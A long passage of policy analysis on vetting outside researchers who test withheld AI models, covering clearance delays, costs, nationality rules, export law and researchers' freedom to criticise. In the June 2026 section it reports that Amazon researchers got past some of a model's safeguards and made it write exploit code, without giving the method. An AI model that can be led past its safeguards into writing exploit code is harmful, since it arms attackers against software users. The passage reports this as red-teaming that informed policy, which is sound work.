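| Sabotage | Moderately | Few outsiders need permission to change a model, so the developer can afford to check them closely | A second person to review every change |
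| Accidental exposure | Hardly at all | Honest and careful people still make mistakes | Training, isolated test systems and checks on settings |

Vetting is hardest to replace as a safeguard against leaks of company secrets, because a developer can't erase what a researcher remembers. The ten people in Herbig's study who passed on secrets from memory had already lost their access, so cancelling their accounts would not have stopped them. But continuous vetting normally ends when a person leaves the job that required it, so it offers little protection against someone who decides to talk years later.

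## How long would it take, and what would it cost?

An outside researcher who applies through a contractor can expect to wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance and six and a half months for a Secret one. In September 2026 DCSA told contractors that the average Top Secret case took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. The average Secret case took 197 days, with 21, 59 and 117 for the same stages, according to ClearanceJobs. At both levels, adjudication now takes longer than investigation.

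### Why the official figures disagree

Most published clearance times leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Congress introduced this "fastest 90 percent" measure in 2004, and officials began replacing it with an average of all cases only in 2026. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that an initial Top Secret clearance took 206 days by the old measure in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The Performance Accountability Council has since reported a large improvement.

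| Cases measured, from start to decision | Period | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | January–March 2025 | 122 days | 206 days |
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Contractor staff, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Contractor staff, all cases | Reported September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

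The first contractor row comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The second row is higher partly because it includes the slow cases, so the difference doesn't prove that contractors' waits got longer. For investigations alone, including the slow cases raised the government-wide average for April to June 2026 from 67 days to 82 for Top Secret and from 49 to 57 for Secret.

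The contractor rows are the better guide for most outside researchers. For an expert whom an agency hires directly, the wait might be closer to the government-wide times.

Even these numbers may be inaccurate. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures were wrong, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials said they had corrected the main error, a faulty calculation method, for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

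### A queue that moved

The government's backlog of investigations peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, the year before DCSA was set up. It fell to about 290,000 by September 2024 and about 100,000 by January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). But each finished investigation then goes to an adjudicator, and at ISOO's March meeting a DCSA adviser said the push to finish investigations had created a new backlog at adjudication of 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases. She expected decisions to speed up by the next quarter. The September figures show little sign of that, but they use a different measure, so it is hard to be sure.

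The investigation queue is also growing again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report counts 121,000 open cases in mid-2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) counts more than 152,000 for the same quarter. The supplement reports a surge in new requests, as well as 27,000 follow-ups on continuous-vetting alerts, three times as many as when the quarter began.

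DCSA hopes that AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". This sounds like help with sorting and checking information during an investigation. A person would still make the final judgement, as DCSA (2026) promises in a plan published in June that "people will own every trust decision".

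AI can't cut the total wait to hours unless the other steps also get faster. Even if every investigation finished instantly, the average contractor would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance and 138 days for a Secret one.

Software that some agencies use to adjudicate simple cases can let people start work more than 20 days sooner, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A researcher with foreign co-authors and recent cannabis use would probably still need a human adjudicator.

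### Clearing the organisation

An evaluator that needs its own facility clearance faces a second wait. DCSA's plan aims to process 90 percent of cases, including the check for foreign ownership, within 14 days of receiving an organisation's paperwork, and the rest within 30 days. If an organisation needs a remedy for foreign influence, DCSA aims to have it in place within another 45 days on average. DCSA hopes to meet these targets with a new computer system that it expects to finish by the end of September 2027, so they don't indicate how long an evaluator would wait now.

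The targets also don't remove the wait for people to be cleared, so 14 days is realistic only if the organisation's key managers already hold clearances or can get interim ones.

Getting secure space accredited takes even longer. Contractors said at ISOO's meeting that the government was taking 12 to 18 months to accredit facilities. Approval of a classified computer system takes 64 days on average, but an evaluator first needs a secure space to put the computers in.

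### Who pays?

Researchers don't pay for their own clearances. DCSA charges the agencies that order investigations, and the Pentagon normally pays for investigations of contractors' staff. The price depends on the level of investigation and changes over time, so an agency planning a programme for AI researchers would need the current rates.

The government also pays for the IT systems that support these investigations. Czyz reports that the Pentagon spent $2.4 billion through 2024 on a new vetting system and the old ones it is meant to replace, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. At around two million checks a year, the planned $2.2 billion comes to about $160 per check. That average includes many checks that are much simpler than a clearance investigation.

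Overseeing cleared organisations costs extra. GAO found that DCSA used more than 470 staff and spent over $160 million on this in fiscal year 2025, or about $13,000 for each cleared facility. A small evaluator with no classified material on site should cost less to oversee than a weapons manufacturer, but GAO's total doesn't show how much less.

None of this includes what the evaluator spends. There is no reliable standard figure for the cost of a small research group's security officer, because the job could take an existing employee a few hours a week or require a full-time hire. A non-profit with twelve staff would have to pay a thirteenth salary for a full-time officer. Some duties take little time. For example, contractors have designed a one-hour insider-threat course that DCSA accepts in place of its own five-hour one.

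A secure room has no dependable typical price either, because the price depends on its size, the rent, how much of the building needs altering and how much protection the government wants against electronic eavesdropping. Contractors complained in March that a draft government tool for judging eavesdropping risk rated almost everything as high risk, which would force companies into expensive refits. An evaluator that needs six desks for four months would do better to work at a site that somebody else has already secured.

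### Measured against the pace of AI

Full vetting would take longer than the government's 30-day pre-release review of a covered model, even if agencies met the council's targets of 75 days for Top Secret and 40 days for Secret.

Outside assessments are short too. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, Transluce, one of the four groups that OpenAI has let in, has six weeks for its first assessment. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

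If a new model became the most capable every seven weeks, a researcher who waited the average 243 days for a Top Secret clearance would miss nearly five such models. If the lead changed half as often, the researcher would still miss two.

The delay matters less to researchers studying a lasting problem, such as how developers monitor their models, than to those who want to test a particular model before its release. It also matters less if a model stays withheld for a long time. But if a test is meant to inform a release decision, the clearance has to arrive before that decision is made.

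### Six people, three starting points

Apollo's team doesn't need clearances for its work at OpenAI, but it would if an agency wanted a similar assessment that involved Top Secret information. In this example, all six people are US citizens, and a cleared contractor takes them on as consultants, so Apollo itself needs no facility clearance. Day 1 is the day they start their clearance forms.

| | Nobody cleared | Interim access | Standing pool |
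|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the assessment | Day 244 | About day 25 | About day 3 |
| Last day, four months later | Day 365 | About day 146 | About day 124 |
| Time left in a 30-day review that began on day 1 | None | About 6 days | About 28 days |
| Vetting complete before work starts | Full investigation and decision | First checks only | Full investigation and decision, then continuous vetting |

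If none of the six people already has a clearance, a four-month assessment takes a year at the average processing speed. Together they would spend 48 months waiting to do 24 months of work. They could do other things while they waited, but their employer couldn't safely commit them to another long project.

The average also understates a team's likely wait, because the team needs all its members. The old official measure left out the slowest tenth of cases. If each of the six members has a one-in-ten chance of being in that group, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent.

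In mid-2026, investigators rejected 2.9 percent of cases at the outset and returned the forms for correction, which took an average of 12.5 days. At that rate, a team of six would have roughly a one-in-six chance of at least one rejection.

Outright refusal is less likely. The head of DOHA told ISOO's meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the six would be refused is still about 11 percent. These calculations hold only if the six cases are independent and AI researchers resemble other applicants, which they may not.

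**Interim access.** The 24-day delay in the table comes from a related measure, the average time agencies took in mid-2026 to decide that someone in a Top Secret-level post could start work before full vetting ended. The average at the Secret level was 11 days. About 80 percent of people in vetting don't have to wait for a final decision before starting, according to the council's supplement. But permission to start a job doesn't include access to classified information, so the wait for an interim clearance could be different.

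If the estimate is about right, the government would decide whether to clear the team 97 days after the team finished its assessment, too late to affect the project. But the investigation would probably end while the team was still working, so it might expose a serious problem in time to remove someone.

In a **standing pool**, the six people go through the same eight-month process before anyone knows which model they will test. The table allows two days to transfer their clearances, the longest time DCSA recently reported for transfers within the Department of War. The transfer would take longer if the new agency wanted a polygraph or if the work needed access to SCI, which has its own approval process. An Air Force pilot project cut SCI approval time by 60 to 80 percent, and a Pentagon official estimated that this recovered about $100 million a year in billable contractor work.

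### Which remedies would help?

Interim access is the easiest remedy because it already exists. It would suit a short test that exposed little, such as one run through a monitored interface. It makes less sense for someone who can copy weights, because that person could do permanent damage before the background investigation found anything.

Transferring existing clearances helps only researchers who already have them. Many people are cleared. DCSA has about 984,000 contractor enrolments in continuous vetting, and some of these contractors work on AI or cybersecurity. A programme that had to start next month could recruit them first, but it would recruit former officials and defence specialists more readily than academics.

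Transfers can also stall. ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved continuous-vetting alerts have kept some cleared employees from moving to new positions or programmes. Contractors say they have no reliable timetable for when DCSA will resolve the alerts. Under the new rules, someone who has been away from government work for more than five years must repeat initial vetting.

A standing pool is the only remedy discussed here that would fully vet people who don't yet have clearances and still let them start quickly. The rules bar contractors from building one in anticipation of future work, so an agency would have to run it and give the members real classified work. Occasional exercises on the government's secret benchmarks might qualify, but membership without any work probably wouldn't.

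The pool would need to be much larger than one team. If each member had a 50 percent chance of being free when a model arrived, a pool of 12 would have six or more members available only 61 percent of the time. Raising that above 90 percent would take 17 members. If the test needed two biologists and two cybersecurity experts, the pool would have to be even larger. The agency would also have to choose the experts before it knew what the next model could do.

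The talent reserve that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11 could become such a pool, but setting it up wouldn't give its members clearances. Work on the reserve must start by 3 October 2026. At current processing speeds for contractors, someone who joined and filled in the forms that day would get a Top Secret clearance in early June 2027.

For the reserve to help with model testing, the government would have to sponsor members for clearances when they join rather than when it calls on them. It would also have to agree with developers in advance on what the experts could see and where they would work. Otherwise a team could have its clearances on day 3 and spend the rest of a 30-day review negotiating access.

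## What would happen to researchers who are not US citizens?

Researchers who are not US citizens can't get a US security clearance, even if they have a green card and have lived in the country for 30 years. This rule appears in DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. According to ClearanceJobs (2018), the only exception for permanent residents is the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which is rare.

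A contractor has to see original or certified proof of citizenship from anyone who applies as a citizen. A naturalisation certificate counts as proof just as a birth certificate does, so an engineer who became a citizen last month can apply on the same terms as one born in the United States.

### The exception

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can grant a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) to a non-citizen with unusual skills urgently needed for a particular government contract, if no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it. The LAA covers one project at Secret level or below, and DCSA cancels it when the project ends. If the holder sees classified information outside the project, DCSA treats that as a security breach.

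An LAA never gives access to:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data about nuclear weapons, or the related category called Formerly Restricted Data
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as the details of government encryption
- information that US officials have not approved for release to the holder's own country
- information that another government supplied, unless, according to DCSA, that government consents in writing
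- NATO information, unless the holder is a citizen of a NATO country, has a NATO clearance certificate and is working on a specific NATO contract

To apply, the contractor must first get either an export licence from the State Department or a written decision that the information may go to the person's country. It must also submit a plan for controlling what the person can access. The investigation is as deep as the one for Top Secret, although the person can see nothing above Secret. Anyone who has lived abroad in the past ten years may have to fill in extra forms for those countries. Non-citizens can't get interim access while they wait.

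The government doesn't seem to publish how many LAAs it grants. The regulation reserves them for "rare circumstances", so the number is probably small.

An LAA would be of little use for the classified AI testing that the public knows about. The National Security Agency leads the government's classified cyber benchmark, and much of its material probably counts as intelligence or communications security information, which an LAA does not cover. Tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons involve Restricted Data, which is also excluded. A foreign researcher might get an LAA for a narrow Secret-level test at the Pentagon, but the contractor would have to explain why no US citizen could do the work.

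A foreign evaluator could instead use a clearance from its own government. When a US contractor wants to hire a foreign company for classified work, DCSA can ask the company's government to confirm that the company is cleared. This might suit a British testing company whose staff already hold British clearances. The contractor would still need an export authorisation, and it couldn't use this route for an unclassified model.

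### Americans with ties abroad

A US citizen who also holds another nationality can get a clearance. Tully Legal, a law firm that handles clearance cases, says the government no longer discriminates against dual citizens "at least in theory", but warns that they can have a hard time. Foreign relatives don't disqualify a citizen either, though adjudicators will ask about them.

Suppose two sisters from Shanghai both test AI models in Boston and call their parents in China every week. One has become a US citizen and the other has a green card. The citizen can apply for a clearance, explain her family ties and appeal if an agency refuses her. An agency will consider the green card holder's ties only if it needs her badly enough to seek a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for her.

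### How many researchers would the rule exclude?

There is no good public figure for how many AI researchers lack US citizenship. The usual statistics are based on where researchers were born or studied, which doesn't determine whether they are eligible for a clearance.

Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. This group includes naturalized citizens and Americans who took a degree abroad, all of whom are eligible for clearances. Nearly all non-citizens were born abroad, so requiring clearances could exclude at most about 70 percent of these researchers, and probably considerably fewer. If half of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group were US citizens, the requirement would exclude 35 percent of leading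 researchers.

A second set of figures comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy and tracked where AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees. Just Security reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Most of them were presumably Chinese citizens when they started university, but some have since become US citizens.

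Just Security also reports that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That seems too high for the whole group, because Chinese universities and companies publish a lot of AI research. The figure may cover only an elite subset.

These statistics also don't cover outside testers specifically. A rule that excluded a third of the staff at an evaluator in California could exclude nearly everyone at one in London.

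### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied a nationality rule to two commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few approved partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about this.

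On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring the company to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere. Kahn (2026) reported that night that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

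Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

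On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter gave no such exemption for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. The company had also trained a new filter that, by its own measurements, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 was available again to some US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including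 its international partners.

In the published account, nobody assessed researchers individually. The first letter excluded people because of their nationality, and the second let some of them back in because of their employer. A Chinese engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but a Canadian professor with no link to an approved organisation could not.

An independent researcher would also have had trouble getting onto the list. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations had approved access by August, still without any published criteria. De Mooy argues that researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place.

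### When does access count as an export?

The government based the June order on export law. Under that law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The person's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a release to someone who was born in Iran and later became Canadian is an export to Canada.

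Export law and the clearance rules define outsiders differently. Under export law, permanent residents, refugees and certain other protected people are not foreign persons.

| Researcher | Eligible for a US clearance? | A foreign person in export law? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen who is also an Indian citizen | Yes | No |
| Indian citizen with a green card | No | No |
| Refugee in the United States | No | No |
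| Indian citizen on a US work visa | No | Yes |
| British citizen working in London | No | Yes |

A developer that required clearances would therefore turn away permanent residents to whom it could lawfully show export-controlled technology.

It is doubtful whether using a model counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because someone who sends a prompt gets back an answer and never sees the weights, source code or design. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three earlier BIS opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't have that power now.

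The government could reply that access does give away the technology, because users could distill the model (train an imitation on its answers). Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled person can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but giving a foreigner the finished program is not a deemed export. If knowledge that takes much more work to extract doesn't count, it is difficult to see why a chatbot's answers should.

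A better argument for the government is that a particular answer can itself be controlled technology. If a model explains how to make a controlled item, the developer may have released that information to whoever asked. Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities try to get this kind of answer. However, the June letter covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled information they had produced.

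The law is clearer about weights. According to Harvard Law Review, direct access to them is probably a release of technology. A Biden administration rule would have added the weights of some advanced models to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. For now, a foreign researcher who only sends queries has a good argument that no export has taken place, but that argument is much weaker if the researcher downloads weights.

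The June order's other legal basis was a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. That rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered the citizens of every country. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, although it accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave BIS some factual basis for concern. The courts may never decide whether the order was legal, because the government withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit began.

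### Technology control plans

Companies that make aircraft, weapons and computer chips have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, the written access rules that some cleared companies with foreign owners also need. BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular checks that the plan is working.

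Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt these plans, but also log what people ask and what the model answers. An aircraft manufacturer can keep a log of who opened which drawings, but a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file. The logs would discourage misuse and show what had happened if a developer had to report a violation.

For the screening, Just Security recommends a test from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and military information. The section doesn't bar people from seeing military technology because of their nationality alone. Their employer can rely on a clearance from the government of the country where it operates, or check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens,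 and business or financial ties. Because the section refers to a host government, it seems meant for companies abroad, so a US developer could copy its method but could not simply claim its legal protection.

The test would distinguish between people whom a nationality rule treats alike. A Chinese citizen who left China at 18, has no business there and rarely goes back might pass, while a Canadian who runs a company in Shenzhen might not. But the test also covers contact with a country's citizens, and a Chinese researcher who talks to her parents every week has a lot of contact. If developers treated family phone calls as disqualifying, they would still exclude most Chinese nationals.

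Just Security's proposal to match checks to access would apply this review of contacts to people who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests. The review would be harder to do well for a visiting researcher, because a developer knows less about a visitor than about someone who has worked there for three years.

### Who would still need a licence?

Vetting doesn't replace a licence where export law requires one. Citizens of many US partner countries can receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. To give a Chinese researcher controlled technology, a developer would have to apply for a licence naming the researcher and submit a CV, which officials would check for signs that the technology might go elsewhere. They could approve the application on condition that the developer followed a technology control plan. Until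 they did, the researcher would have to stay away from the controlled work, and the wait could easily outlast a short evaluation.

Military information is even harder to share with Chinese nationals, because the US government's policy is to refuse them ITAR licences. A tester can't always know beforehand whether a model's next answer will contain ordinary controlled technology or military data. Just Security concludes that developers may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, such as some chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations.

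Researchers who are not US citizens could still do a lot of work. A Chinese researcher could study whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it detects a test, since neither question requires the model to describe a weapon. The developer would have to keep these tests separate from those involving weapons, and log both.

### The British approach

Britain puts more weight than the United States on where applicants have lived and less on their citizenship. Its three best-known levels of national security vetting normally require applicants to have lived in the UK for about three years (the Counter-Terrorist Check), five years (the Security Check, which allows regular access to Secret material) or ten years (Developed Vetting, which allows regular access to Top Secret material). Officials can make exceptions to these guidelines. Some posts are open only to British citizens,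 but foreigners can get clearances for others. As in the United States, applicants need a sponsor.

The residence requirement exists because investigators want enough years of history to examine, and they can check British police, credit and employment records much more easily than records in another country.

The British and US systems can reach opposite results for people in similar situations. An Indian citizen who has worked in London for 12 years could be a reasonable candidate for a British Security Check, but an Indian citizen who has spent 12 years in Boston is ineligible under the US citizenship rule. A British citizen who has just come home after a decade in California might have trouble getting a Security Check, while an American who has spent a decade in London can apply for a US clearance, though the investigation may take longer.

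A developer that wanted to check outside researchers itself could ask for five years of verifiable history, wherever the person lived, and consider nationality separately. This would still be harder for people from countries that keep poor records or don't share them, but they could meet the requirement by living long enough in a country with better records.

### Is nationality a good test of risk?

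There are serious reasons to treat citizens and foreigners differently. A foreign government has more power over its own citizens than over other people, and it can threaten their relatives who still live under its control. US investigators can't interview a researcher's old neighbours in Beijing as they could in Boston. A foreign citizen who steals a model's weights can also go home, where US prosecutors may not be able to reach them. And a nationality rule is simple to apply, because an official can check a passport instead of judging someone's character.

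There is also some evidence that foreign loyalties matter. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's AI secrets, was a Chinese national with a company in China. In Herbig's study of American spies, loyalty to another country or cause was more often the main motive after 1989 than before.

However, everyone in that study was American. Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes and Edward Snowden all met the citizenship requirement. But the government gives hardly any foreigners the access they would need to betray its secrets, so these cases can't show how the risk from foreigners compares with the risk from citizens. The case for a nationality rule depends heavily on that comparison.

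Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers apply for access to a withheld model, and 600 of them are US citizens. One in 1,000 of the citizens is hostile, as is one in 100 of the other 400 applicants. A rule admitting only US citizens would keep out four hostile people and 396 honest ones. It would reduce the share of hostile people among those admitted from about 1 in 217 to 1 in 1,000.

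If the developer instead checked the 400 foreigners' contacts, the check might catch half of the hostile researchers and wrongly flag a tenth of the rest. It would then keep out two hostile people and about 40 honest ones, and about 1 in 370 of those admitted would be hostile. The developer would admit two more hostile people and about 356 more honest researchers. That could be a good trade-off for monitored queries but a terrible one for weights that can be copied.

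If noncitizens were no more likely to be hostile than citizens, a nationality rule would exclude 400 people without changing the risk from each person admitted. It would reduce the total risk only by admitting fewer people, and a developer could achieve the same reduction by excluding 400 people at random.

Just Security argues that shutting out foreign talent would push researchers towards China, the main alternative destination, where the government recruits top scientists through programmes such as Qiming. The argument is strong when applied to jobs. *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, published by The Information, reports that the June order raised fears of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. The argument is weaker for outside researchers, because few people would leave the country over a two-week experiment. More likely, nobody would do the experiment, or somebody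 less suited to it would.

The nationality rule is probably defensible for common skills, since there are plenty of good American researchers and only a few outsiders need the most sensitive access. It is harder to defend when a test depends on one of a handful of specialists, such as someone who has spent years studying how a particular kind of model represents information internally. The government accepts this in principle, since it created LAAs for people with skills it can't find among citizens.

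A strict nationality rule would make testing less independent. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Under such a rule, most of the institute's staff could not have taken part. The remaining testers would have been Americans, subject to a government that later publicly disputed with Anthropic whether those safeguards worked. Foreign testers are useful in such a dispute because neither side employs them or can easily punish them.

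Researchers who are not US citizens may have other loyalties. The AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the British government, which has its own interest in what American models can do. A developer can address this by bringing in testers from more than one country and having them work on the developer's servers, so that no government gets a copy of the model.

Allied governments would also notice if their researchers were excluded. RUSI argues that the June shutdown strengthened calls in Europe for home-grown AI, because it showed that allies could lose access to a frontier model overnight. The European Commission had warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". A US official could reply that allies will always want their own models and that Washington shouldn't weaken its security to reassure them. But the United States already shares classified information with allies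 under formal agreements, so it would be odd to be stricter about an unclassified commercial model.

Some of the practical problems in June would not affect a programme for outside researchers. Anthropic had to turn the models off because it couldn't check the nationality of so many users at once, but it could easily check the passports of 50 visiting researchers. A nationality rule for them would be workable, so anyone who objects to it has to argue that it excludes the wrong people.

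## Would cleared researchers stay free to criticise?

US clearance rules don't test what applicants think of companies, so a cleared researcher could call an AI developer reckless and keep the clearance. But the researcher would depend on the government for access, and presidents and officials have used clearances against people who opposed them. The developer would usually keep its own controls too, because a clearance doesn't cancel the researcher's contract with the developer.

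Whoever controls access to a withheld model may be able to refuse a critic entry, withdraw their access later, or stop them from publishing. Refusing entry is the hardest to detect, because the public never learns what the excluded researcher would have found. The power to withdraw access can influence researchers even if nobody uses it, because a researcher who wants to test the next model has a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

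| Power | If the developer is the gatekeeper | If the government is | If an independent body is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse entry | It turns down a team or vetoes one member | No agency sponsors the researcher, or an adjudicator refuses the clearance | It rejects the researcher, under whatever rules it has adopted |
| Withdraw access | It ends the contract, declines to renew it or closes the account | It suspends the clearance or decides that the researcher no longer has a need to know | It suspends its approval |
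| Stop publication | It relies on a confidentiality agreement | It classifies the findings or requires a review before publication | It has no such power unless researchers sign one over |

A clearance requirement would normally give the government powers over researchers in addition to the developer's. A cleared evaluator working in a company's offices could need approval from both before starting work and again before publishing her report. Approval from an independent body would also help little if the developer could still refuse.

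### What the courts will review

The main court decision on clearances is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, and he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but could not decide whether Egan deserved a clearance. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who will keep secrets is a job for the executive branch unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

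Many lower courts have since read *Egan* as limiting their own review as well as the board's. They generally won't hear an argument that an agency misjudged someone's debts or foreign relatives, and they have often dismissed discrimination claims that would require them to re-examine the agency's judgment.

A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution. The CIA had dismissed him after he told it that he was gay. The Court wouldn't let him argue that the dismissal was simply unreasonable. Judges have disagreed about how far the ruling applies to clearances.

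A researcher who believed an agency had refused her a clearance because of her articles would have to bring a free-speech claim and prove that motive. That would be difficult if the agency's statement of reasons listed only an unpaid tax bill and a friend in Shanghai. She could contest those reasons in the administrative appeal open to contractor staff, but an adjudicator who disliked her articles could uphold the refusal without mentioning them.

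### From Oppenheimer to Krebs

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later advised the government and opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 a three-member board appointed by the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on his clearance. It found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his access. The majority said his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future work. The commission then ruled against him by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract ran out.

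Besides his opinions, the case against Oppenheimer concerned his close ties to Communists and his admission that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. The Atomic Energy Commission based its final decision on his character and associations and said it was not punishing him for his views. But it had known about most of this for years and had cleared him anyway. The Energy Department threw out the decision in 2022, long after his death, because the commission had broken its own rules.

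Adjudicators today are supposed to follow published guidelines. Those guidelines didn't protect Chris Krebs, who ran the government's cybersecurity agency until President Trump dismissed him in November 2020 for defending the security of that year's election. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs still held. He also told them to suspend clearances held by people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

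SentinelOne said the order affected fewer than ten of its staff. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the order from outside the company. An AI evaluation group could be in a worse position than SentinelOne, which sold most of its products to customers who didn't care whether its staff had clearances. A group of twelve that depended on classified testing could lose its work because of one member's public statements, and its director would know that when hiring.

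Trump issued similar orders in early 2025 against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who investigated him. The orders suspended staff clearances and threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Several firms made deals with the White House and promised free legal work. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won permanent injunctions from federal trial judges in May and June 2025.

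Mark Zaid is a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, including an intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke access to classified information for Zaid and 14 other people. In December, Judge Amir Ali issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from applying the order to Zaid. Zaid had argued that the government skipped its usual individual assessment and punished him for representing clients it disliked. He didn't ask the court to decide whether he could be trusted with secrets, which *Egan* might have prevented it from doing. Agencies could still revoke his clearance for other reasons through their normal process.

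These rulings give critics more protection than a simple reading of *Egan* would suggest, but they came from trial courts, and the government appealed. The lawyers also had unusually good evidence, because the president had published orders that named them and stated his grievances. A researcher whom an official quietly left off a list would have no comparable evidence. Zaid also went without access for nine months before he won, which is longer than any of OpenAI's current outside assessments is due to last.

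### Permission to publish

Everyone given access to classified information signs a lifelong agreement to protect it. People with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the most tightly held intelligence, also agree to submit writing on related subjects to the government before they show it to a publisher or anyone else without clearance. This requirement, called prepublication review, continues after they leave the job.

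The Supreme Court upheld the system in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a critical book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. Although the government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, the Court made him give up his earnings from it because he had broken his agreement. Five former officials later argued that the reviews had become slow and vague enough to violate free speech, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021.

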